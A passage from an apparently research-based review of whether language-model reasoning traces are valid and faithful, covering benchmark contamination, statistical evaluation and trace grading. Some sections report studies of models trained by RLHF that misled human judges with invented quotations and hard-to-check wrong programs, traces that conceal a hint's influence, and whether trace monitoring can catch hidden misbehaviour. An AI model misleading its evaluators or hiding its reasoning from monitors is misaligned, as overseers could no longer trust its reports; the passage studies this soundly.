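They also point out that iGSM's training questions always ask for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. A model could therefore ignore the question, follow the chain to its end and still appear to have chosen the right steps. To test this, they kept the problem text and asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, a question about salivary glands needs only the first three steps, but a model that ignored the question would go on to calculate the organs. On problems generated with 20 operations, the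 share of correctly answered questions whose solutions included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. On problems with more irrelevant statements, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were on the way to the end of the original chain.

So the habit exists, but it is far from a full explanation. A model that always followed the chain to its end would add unnecessary steps to most of its solutions when the question changed. At least 90% of this model's correct solutions had no unnecessary steps, so what it calculated must have depended on the question.

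Ye and colleagues had seen unnecessary steps in the same test and interpreted them as planning errors. On the easier version of iGSM, in more than half of the cases where the model wrote an unnecessary step, the classifier had wrongly marked that step's quantity as needed. Puduppully and colleagues studied only the written traces, so their reply doesn't address this evidence. But a classifier shows only that a model's internal state contains some information, not whether the model uses it. To show that the model follows a plan, researchers would have to change the part of the internal state that the classifier reads and see whether the solution changes with it.

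### The case against treating traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from such experiments that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking", because those words suggest that the text shows how the model reached its answer. They think the text may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

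Kambhampati and colleagues criticise, among other things, DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment", when R1-Zero appeared to realise something partway through a solution. They argue that a person who says "aha" has changed their mind, but a language model has no such internal state to change, because the only difference at the next step is one more token in its input. That argument seems too quick, because the model chose the token through internal computation over everything before it, and Ye and colleagues used classifiers to find information in that computation that the model never wrote down. Whether any particular "aha" marks a real change in that computation is an empirical question.

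They also object to treating a long trace as a sign of effort. In *Beyond Semantics*, trace length followed the difficulty of the search closely on mazes like those in training, but not at all on cave-like ones. In a related test, a model trained on mazes received 100 grids with open space between the start and the goal, where the search is trivial. It solved five and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

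Bhambri and colleagues showed different kinds of traces to 100 people and asked whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored 3.3 out of 5, while the short, correct traces that the researchers generated with their own rules scored 4.9. Yet training on R1's traces produced the most accurate models in all but one case. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a study in which people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to trust an answer, whether or not it was right. They recommend checking the answer itself and letting developers optimize traces purely for accuracy, even if nobody can read them.

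Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that traces help models and that some traces can be read as sensible reasoning, but they think this readability may be an accident of the training data that users can't rely on. Their claim also doesn't cover a model's commands to external tools, which the tool must be able to interpret.

Much of their evidence comes from their own group. Kambhampati co-wrote *Beyond Semantics*, the study with Bhambri and the one with Puduppully. These papers show that a trace can help a model without being valid, but not that the traces of large models are usually meaningless. In iGSM, models trained on traces with the right content did far better on long problems than models trained on swapped ones, which is hard to explain if content is irrelevant.

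The disagreement matters in practice because some developers read traces to look for signs of misbehaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to rely on this where safety is critical. Puduppully and colleagues accept that such monitoring can be useful even if traces are imperfect, and cite evidence that models struggle to hide their behaviour on tasks they can solve only by writing out steps. They add that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still be a wrong derivation, so a monitor may get a wrong explanation even from text the model relied on.

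### What small synthetic models can show

Researchers can control everything a small model learns by training it from scratch, and can check every step with a program. This makes small models good for refuting general claims, such as the idea that a model trained only on valid traces will write a valid trace whenever it answers correctly.

These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often something happens in a large model. The 31.6% figure depends on arithmetic with only 23 values, a strict program and a model that had learned its task less well than the original. A single model is also a small sample. Two runs of the same iGSM recipe differed by ten points in accuracy at 23 operations, so smaller differences between kinds of training on those problems mean little.

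The lack of earlier training is a limitation as well as an advantage. A model trained from scratch on swapped traces has learned the word "manatee" only from those problems, so a trace about canned peas doesn't contradict anything it has learned. A model pretrained on ordinary text already associates a written step with the numbers around it. This may be why swapped traces stopped helping when the maze researchers moved to Qwen3-8B. But they also fine-tuned that model in a different way and on less data, and it may already have been trained on similar mazes.

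A more informative experiment would train a large pretrained model on iGSM problems too long for it to solve without writing out steps, and compare training on correct traces, swapped traces and no traces. This model would be much closer to those in use, and the program could check every step it writes.

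## What a higher GSM8K score does and does not show

A program can check every step in iGSM, but most evidence for these training methods, including STaR and iterative preference optimisation, comes from final-answer scores on GSM8K and similar benchmarks. Training can raise such a score for at least five reasons, and separating them takes different comparisons:

| What training may have improved | Comparison that would isolate it |
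|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Have both models write their calculations as code and let a program run it |
| Answer format | Test both models with several prompts, and have people read answers that the grader rejects |
| Familiarity with GSM8K's types of problem | Alter the problems so that they need different steps |
| Recall of test problems from pretraining | Test both models on new problems of the same difficulty |
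| Inference | Control for the other four, then check the steps |

### A gain from 80% to 84%

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on the 1,319 test problems from 80% to 84%, or from 1,055 correct answers to 1,108. The gain could be partly luck, because another set of 1,319 problems might have suited the original model better. A score *p* on *n* problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

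which is 1.1 percentage points for the first score and 1.0 for the second. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.1² + 1.0²), or 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points.

Both models answered the same problems, though, so only the problems on which they differ matter. If the trained model solves *b* problems that the original missed and misses *c* that the original solved, the standard error is

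$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 103 and *c* = 50, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the interval narrows to 2.2–5.8 points. The gain is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of problems. But the interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, or for the advantage of reporting the best of many saved versions, as An and colleagues did.

Suppose both models also try 1,205 new problems of the same difficulty, and the score rises only from 78% to 79%. If the trained model solves 76 problems that the original missed and misses 64 that the original solved, the gain is 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.9. The GSM8K gain is 3.0 points larger, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.7 for the difference. Some of the GSM8K gain was therefore probably specific to those problems, but the estimate of how much is very rough, even with more than a thousand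 problems in each set.

If the model had gained four points on the new problems too, recall of individual test problems would be a poor explanation. The gain could still come from better arithmetic, a better answer format or familiarity with short word problems, since these help equally on both sets.

### New problems of the same difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a set, GSM1k, built at Scale AI. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. Other annotators, asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems,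 so GSM1k doesn't seem harder, at least for people.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops solved many problems they could not have seen, so they had learned more than memorized answers.

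Some of the smaller drops are less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues describe their p-values as two-tailed, but the numbers match a one-tailed test, so they are half as large as they should be. For instance, Yi-34B-Chat's 3.5-point drop has a listed p-value of 0.03 that should be 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models with larger drops tended to assign higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test set, as they would if they had been trained on it, but the correlation was only moderate. The Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K examples. The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained on data that resembles GSM8K, or picked the model version that scored best on it.

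*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that models could also score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K because the new problems are harder in some way that wasn't controlled for. If so, the scores of models from before GSM8K's release should drop too, even though those models couldn't have trained on it. Zhang and colleagues found little difference for two such models, but one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set, so its scores could hardly have differed.

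The choice of prompt can affect a model's score more than the choice of problems. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with one that used other worked examples and a different answer format. With the first prompt it did 3.1 points better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and with the second it did 6.4 points worse. If a model had a similar problem with the prompt before training, then training that only taught it the expected format could look like a large improvement in reasoning.

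### The same problems with other names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models that solve a problem can still solve it when its details change. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A template for the baker problem would vary the trays, the rolls per tray and the rolls sold, but never let the baker sell more rolls than he has. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and GSM-NoOp, a version with one irrelevant clause.

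| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

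The evidence for the drop in the second column is weak. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) points out that a score on only 100 problems is uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini's 88%, for example, has a 95% interval from about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the altered problems. Tested individually, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Of the other four, three did worse on the altered problems and one did better. The evidence of a general decline across models was borderline.

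Two of those four results may also be errors in the published table. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version score 61% and 74% on the original problems, yet both score exactly 74.6% on the altered ones. The two versions of Gemma 7B also share a score. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so any variation needs explaining. They acknowledged that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but their reply does support comparing each problem with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) made that comparison for 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a significant change in eight, before any correction for running 20 tests.

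Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contain larger numbers. One template about toys has 14 bouncy balls in the original problem and 85 to 200 in the altered versions. Once they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote Python code and an interpreter did the calculations, which suggests that the model's weakness was arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the drop appeared only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and the size of the numbers didn't explain it. The researchers attribute those two cases to patterns learned from training data.

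Arithmetic errors may explain part of Gemma2-9B-it's eight-point drop from GSM8K to the altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not to blame, because 98.3% of the model's written calculations on the altered problems were correct, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But if a problem takes four calculations and any error spoils the answer, those rates would account for about two of the eight points.

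### Irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and her co-authors found the drop on GSM-NoOp statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so a Claude model wrote 945 new ones, and the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem with an added clause that a reasonable reader might take into account, such as a remark that the same bags held 8 kg last season. On the 117 that remained, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is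 not significant.

The post concludes that the models were making a sensible guess about why the extra fact was included. That is plausible for many of the problems, but the filter may also have kept the easiest ones. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the problems, and a second model that did the same sorting kept 36%, though the drop was not significant in that larger set either. Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure in the original study. When one problem asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices.

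Models from 2025 still lost some accuracy on problems altered in other ways. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the meaning of GSM8K problems as well as their wording. Without a filter on the new problems, accuracy fell by about 1% for Grok 3 and 3% for GPT-4.1. With the strictest filter, it fell by 14% and 12%. The drop depends so much on the filter that no single figure describes how robust these models are.

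### Whether trained models lose more than their base models

If training on traces mainly taught models the patterns of GSM8K, trained models should lose more accuracy than their base models when the problems change. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) partially tests this with eight variations of every GSM8K test problem, 10,552 in all. GPT-4 wrote the variations, and human annotators corrected about a fifth of them. Some change the numbers or the wording. Others add an operation, insert a distracting fact, or reverse the problem so that the original answer is given and one of the original numbers must be found.

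The MetaMath models in the table are Mistral and LLaMA-2 models after fine-tuning on 395,000 mathematics examples:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 26.2% | 34% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 56.3% | 28% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.4% | 8.1% | 39% |
| MetaMath-7B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 34% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 29% |
| MetaMath-70B | 82.1% | 59.4% | 28% |

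Whether MetaMath-70B lost more than its base model depends on how the loss is measured. Its accuracy fell 22.7 points from GSM8K to GSM-Plus, while the base model's fell 16.7, but MetaMath-70B lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy because it started higher. A more informative measure is how much of the gain from fine-tuning carried over to GSM-Plus. Fine-tuning added 25.4 points on GSM8K and 19.3 on GSM-Plus, so about three quarters of the gain carried over.

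Part of the shortfall comes from one of the eight variations, which removes a fact that the solution needs. The correct response is to point this out, but the open models nearly always invented a solution, with or without fine-tuning. If training had added the full 25.4 points on the other seven variations and nothing on this one, the average gain would have been 22.2 points. That leaves about three points that training added on GSM8K but not on the altered problems.

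MetaMath's training examples came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so this comparison doesn't test self-generated traces. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL is a closer case because it learned partly from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it scored 43.5 points higher than Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 39.0 points higher on GSM1k, so about nine tenths of the gain carried over to new problems. The 4.5-point difference between the two gains may not be real, because its margin of error is about five points if the scores are treated as independent.

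New problems in the same style are an easier test than problems that need more steps. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at other problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses. We would expect this if the model had learned the type of problem and not a general method.

### Gains from random rewards

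*Spurious Rewards* (2025) showed that a model can improve on a benchmark even when its training contains no information about which answers are right. As Gupta and Joshi recount, the study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the correct answer. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

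In theory, random rewards should have no effect on average. Each trace gets a positive or negative weight by chance, regardless of what it contains, so the updates should cancel out. Researchers have proposed several reasons why they don't.

One possible explanation for the gains is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were very probably in the Qwen model's pretraining data. Its original score could still be low if it seldom used what it had memorized, and almost any further training might make it do so more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. In support of this account, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards produced stable gains on problems that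 could not have been in the pretraining data.

The original study instead attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability and can favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in code, which works well for it, so doing this more often would raise its score. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gain, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. They think that random rewards help when a model is already strong.

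*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depends on how far pretraining has progressed. The earliest saved versions of a model barely improved with either true or random rewards, and later ones improved only with true rewards. During mid-training, a stage near the end, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. This suggests that random rewards may bring out something the model has already learned, which could be either a skill or a set of answers.

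The prompt may have contributed too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen mathematics models are highly sensitive to prompt format, and that some experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Without that instruction, a model can score low at first and then appear to improve just by learning the format.

Whichever explanation is right, comparing a model before and after training isn't enough to show that its rewards taught it to reason. A run with random rewards is a useful control. With that control, at most 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained here clearly depended on rewarding correct answers. Many studies of reasoning traces use Qwen models, whose gains on MATH-500 need particular caution. Recall was measured on MATH-500, not GSM8K, but GSM8K is older than any of these models and could also have been in their training data. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*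 (2026), a contamination test on four small models flagged between 21% and 78% of the GSM8K samples.

### A nearly solved test with errors in its answer key

By 2024, the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, which is close to the highest meaningful score. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined part of the test and found errors in about 5% of the problems it checked. At that rate, about 66 of the 1,319 problems would be faulty, so a rise from 95% to 97% could mean that a model has learned to reproduce errors in the answer key. A perfect score should be possible on the paper's corrected version of the test, but models still made real mistakes on it that the errors in the original had hidden.

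*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found faulty GSM8K problems that the correction had missed. Across the benchmarks it examined, the faults were ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and graders that rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "4.00" where the key has "4".

GSM8K is still useful for small models, which have room to improve on it. For stronger models, researchers have moved to competition problems such as AIME's and to harder collections such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A new AIME appears every year, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the problems, but each year's set has only 30. A four-point gain, which would be fairly convincing on GSM8K, is a little more than one problem on AIME. If a model solves 15 of the 30, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 33% to 67%. Averaging over many attempts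 at each problem makes the score steadier, but it still covers only 30 problems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formula for error bars, which works well for thousands of problems, tends to understate the uncertainty on tests this small.

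## Testing whether a trained model's reasoning is valid

If a trained model still scores higher after controlling for arithmetic, answer format, familiar problem types and recall, the most likely explanation is that it makes better inferences. Confirming this requires grading the reasoning steps, and few studies have done that both before and after training.

### A test to run before and after training

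1. Set aside problems at several levels of difficulty, including some that need more steps than any training problem. New problems are best, though altered GSM8K problems will do.
2. Train a copy of the model on the training problems with only the answers as targets. This is the answer-only baseline.
3. Have the original model and the trained model each write one solution to every test problem, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
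4. Keep the solutions with correct answers and draw a random sample at each level. Draw a smaller sample of the failures too, so that α and β can be calculated.
5. Remove anything that identifies the model, shuffle the solutions together, and give each one to two raters.
6. For each level, report the share of correct-answer solutions with valid steps, next to the accuracy of all three models.

Fine-tuning a model on answers alone gives a baseline for measuring how much the traces add. GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 32 points in STaR's loop, but when Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers alone, it reached 60.0%, about 9 points lower than with traces. On sums of up to five digits, it scored 76.3% with answers alone and 89.5% with the full method, including hints. Where the baseline does as well as the model trained on traces, the problems don't need a written trace, and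 a valid trace is weaker evidence that the model worked out the answer.

Raters also need a rule for what counts as an error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) has a sensible one for a model judge, which looks for the earliest step that contains a miscalculation, a misread quantity, a false assumption or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result doesn't count as a new error, and neither does a valid method that differs from the reference solution. Raters still need to decide in advance how to treat skipped steps, false statements that the solution never uses, and mistakes that the trace later corrects. The decision about corrected mistakes could make a model trained on corrected traces look much better or much worse.

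Reporting validity by difficulty level matters because a better model solves more hard problems, where valid traces are rarer, as in iGSM. Suppose the original model solves 90 easy problems, with valid steps in 95% of them, and 10 hard ones, with valid steps in 50%. After training, it solves 90 easy problems, with valid steps in 96% of them, and 60 hard ones, with valid steps in 60%. Its reasoning has improved at both levels, but the overall share of solutions with valid steps has fallen from 90.5% to 81.6%.

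### Two hundred solutions and two raters

Suppose two raters grade 200 of the trained model's solutions that reach the correct answer. Both accept 136 and both reject 24. Only rater A rejects 26, and only rater B rejects 14. The share of valid solutions is 68% if one rejection is enough to call a solution flawed, and 88% if both raters must reject it.

The raters agree on 80% of the solutions, which sounds better than it is, because two people who accept most solutions will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

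$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Rater A accepts 75% of the solutions and rater B accepts 81%, so *P*ₑ is 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.19, or 0.655. Kappa is then 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Sampling adds more uncertainty. The 95% intervals are 62% to 75% for the 68% estimate and 84% to 93% for the 88% estimate. Together, the two raters' results show only that the valid share is probably between 62% and 93%.

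Now suppose a third rater settles the 40 disputed solutions and accepts 22 of them, which brings the valid share to 79%. The results by level might look like this:

| Steps needed | Accuracy | Answer-only accuracy | Solutions graded | Valid, by the stricter and looser rule | Valid after the third rater (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 96% | 70% | 80 | 80–93% | 89% (82–96%) |
| 5–8 | 80% | 25% | 70 | 69–89% | 80% (71–89%) |
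| 9–12 (beyond training) | 45% | 6% | 50 | 48–80% | 62% (49–75%) |

The bottom row is the most informative about inference, because the model can rarely answer those problems without a trace. Multiplying the row's accuracy by its valid share shows that about 28% of all attempts at these problems reach the right answer through valid steps. CoT-Pass@K extends the same quantity to several attempts. But this row also has the widest interval, which is calculated as if the third rater were always right.

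Comparing two models is even harder. If 71% of 200 solutions from the original model were valid, the estimated gain from training would be 8 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 16.5. Halving the margin of error would take 800 solutions per model. Sampling several solutions to each problem adds less information than using more problems, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If grades on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, four solutions to each of 50 problems provide only as much information as one solution to each of 80 problems.

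### Why a convincing trace may not be valid

Asking people which traces they find more convincing would be much quicker. Zelikman and colleagues did this for 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. Each question came with three explanations in random order: one from GPT-J prompted with worked examples, one from the model trained by STaR, and a human-written one from an existing dataset. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the explanations for ten questions by how well they justified the answer.

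The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original model's than below it (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to rank it above the human explanation than below it (p < 0.001). Those figures would correspond to roughly 57% and 64% of head-to-head comparisons. Zelikman and colleagues think the result shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and they don't conclude that the model explains as well as people do. The dataset supports their interpretation. For example, the human explanation for why the opposite of remembering is forgetting was "Health complications."

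A crowdworker could reasonably rank a trained model's explanation above a poor human one without thinking that the model's explanation was a valid argument. One question described a man who wrongly thought that his Pokémon cards were common and worthless, and asked what they really were. The trained model's explanation was that the answer must be something rare, that Pokémon cards are rare, and that the answer is therefore "rare". The human explanation was a garbled string of capital letters.

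The appendix to the same paper lists more correct answers with bad arguments. Asked what small thing a singer has after catching his foot on a wire, the model writes that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, that he caught his foot and so would stumble, and that the answer is "stumble". Asked what a small dog is barking up after a squirrel runs home, it writes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree". These explanations follow the same format as the good ones, including the "therefore", so a reader who skims could easily miss the fault.

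Training can widen the gap between how convincing a model's answers are and how often they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people, or a reward model trained on their judgments, would approve of. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

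They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which model had produced each one. The people judging answers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to test a program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
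|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The judges' approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges were less accurate than random guessing. The trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being less careful.

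Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original paper's set-up. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never saw the passage, so a model trained on their scores couldn't learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound convincing. When they reran the version with the general reward, using Llama 3.1 and giving the full passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

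They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment, where the code had truncated roughly a third of the prompts. In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers defend the design as realistic because many developers shorten their inputs and human judges often lack time to check a long source. The experiments still show that people can approve more of a model's output without it improving, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward distinguishes correct output from incorrect output.

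### How far to trust a model judge

A model can grade thousands of solutions, which would narrow the sampling intervals considerably. In Mang and colleagues' data on competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human annotators on 88% of 859 solutions (kappa = 0.76). This is well above the agreement between the two raters in the example, although Gemini graded more strictly than the human annotators did.

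If a judge's error rates are known, its results can be corrected. Write *s* for the share of sound solutions it accepts and *e* for the share of flawed ones it accepts. If it accepts a share *g* of all solutions, the true valid share is

$$v = \frac{g - e}{s - e}$$

For Gemini, *s* was 0.83 and *e* was 0.03. If it accepted 60% of a new batch, the valid share would be 0.57 / 0.80, or 71%. But if the new solutions spelled out more steps and Gemini accepted 95% of the valid ones, the valid share at the same 60% acceptance rate would be only 62%. Training often changes how much a model spells out, so people should grade a sample from both models and estimate the error rates separately for each.

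Finding the error in a solution is harder than judging whether the whole solution is correct. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested leading models on two datasets of step-by-step solutions and found that they struggled to locate the first wrong step, even when given the reference solution. The models did better when they first wrote a corrected version that stayed close to the solution being checked. One plausible reason is that a reference solution may take a different route, so a step that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

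Models have improved since then, but even the best commercial judges in LeanPRM's tests often made mistakes on Olympiad proofs. Newer evaluations add safeguards. The judge in *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of matrix calculations, usually solves each problem before reading the solution it is grading, then traces that solution to the first wrong value. The researchers compare the judge's results with those of a symbolic algebra program. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) includes prompts that give the judge one step at a time. Solving the problem first should make the judge harder to sway with a fluent argument, but it doesn't help with mistakes the judge would make itself.

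### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace is faithful if the model actually used it to reach its answer. The grading described above doesn't measure this, so researchers test it by changing the trace or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

Researchers can cut a model's trace short and ask for the answer immediately. In the baker problem, where the solution is "3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 14", they can delete everything after the first equation, or the whole trace. If the model still answers 14 with no trace, it didn't need to write one.

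One test is to insert an error into the trace by changing the 24 to 25, then let the model continue and see whether it answers 15. If it still answers 14, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Only reading the continuation can show which happened, and the difference matters for models trained to repair mistakes.

A tester can plant a hint by adding a remark to the prompt that says most people answer 16. If the model switches its answer to 16 and its trace presents 16 as the result of a calculation, the trace has left out the hint's influence.

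Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the first two tests to a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the trace:

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score, cut short | Score, inserted error |
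|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its trace for algebra but hardly at all for the easy science questions in ARC Easy, which doesn't mean that the science in those traces was wrong. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers without making the model more accurate. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied on their traces less, perhaps because they could answer more questions without them.

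The results of hint tests depend on the choice of hint and, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), on where and how the model receives it. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of hint on competition problems, including claims about what the majority had chosen. They also describe inconsistencies that can be found without hints. In one trace, the model settles on 70 and then gives 777 as its final answer. In another, it states that its result is not among the options, then presents option A as correct. Prompting models to think briefly or not at all made such inconsistencies more common.

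Zelikman and colleagues left some hints in STaR's training data. Asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was "train station". That was the hinted option, so the answer check would pass this trace.

### How training changes faithfulness

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used supervised fine-tuning to train three models on medical, common-sense and mathematics questions. After training on MedQA (medical) or CosmosQA (common-sense), the small model, Llama 3 8B, more often kept its answer when they cut its trace short or replaced part of it with filler. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. One trace produced after fine-tuning repeated the same sentence about a patient's eye pain over and over. Only the GSM8K (mathematics)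 training data contained reasoning steps, so the change in Llama shows what happens when a model learns answers alone, and is little evidence about fine-tuning on self-generated traces.

Developers can also select training traces for faithfulness, with mixed results. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), selecting traces this way made GPT-3.5 more faithful on some tasks but left Llama 3 8B below the baseline on others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, faithfulness rose but accuracy fell by about 20%.

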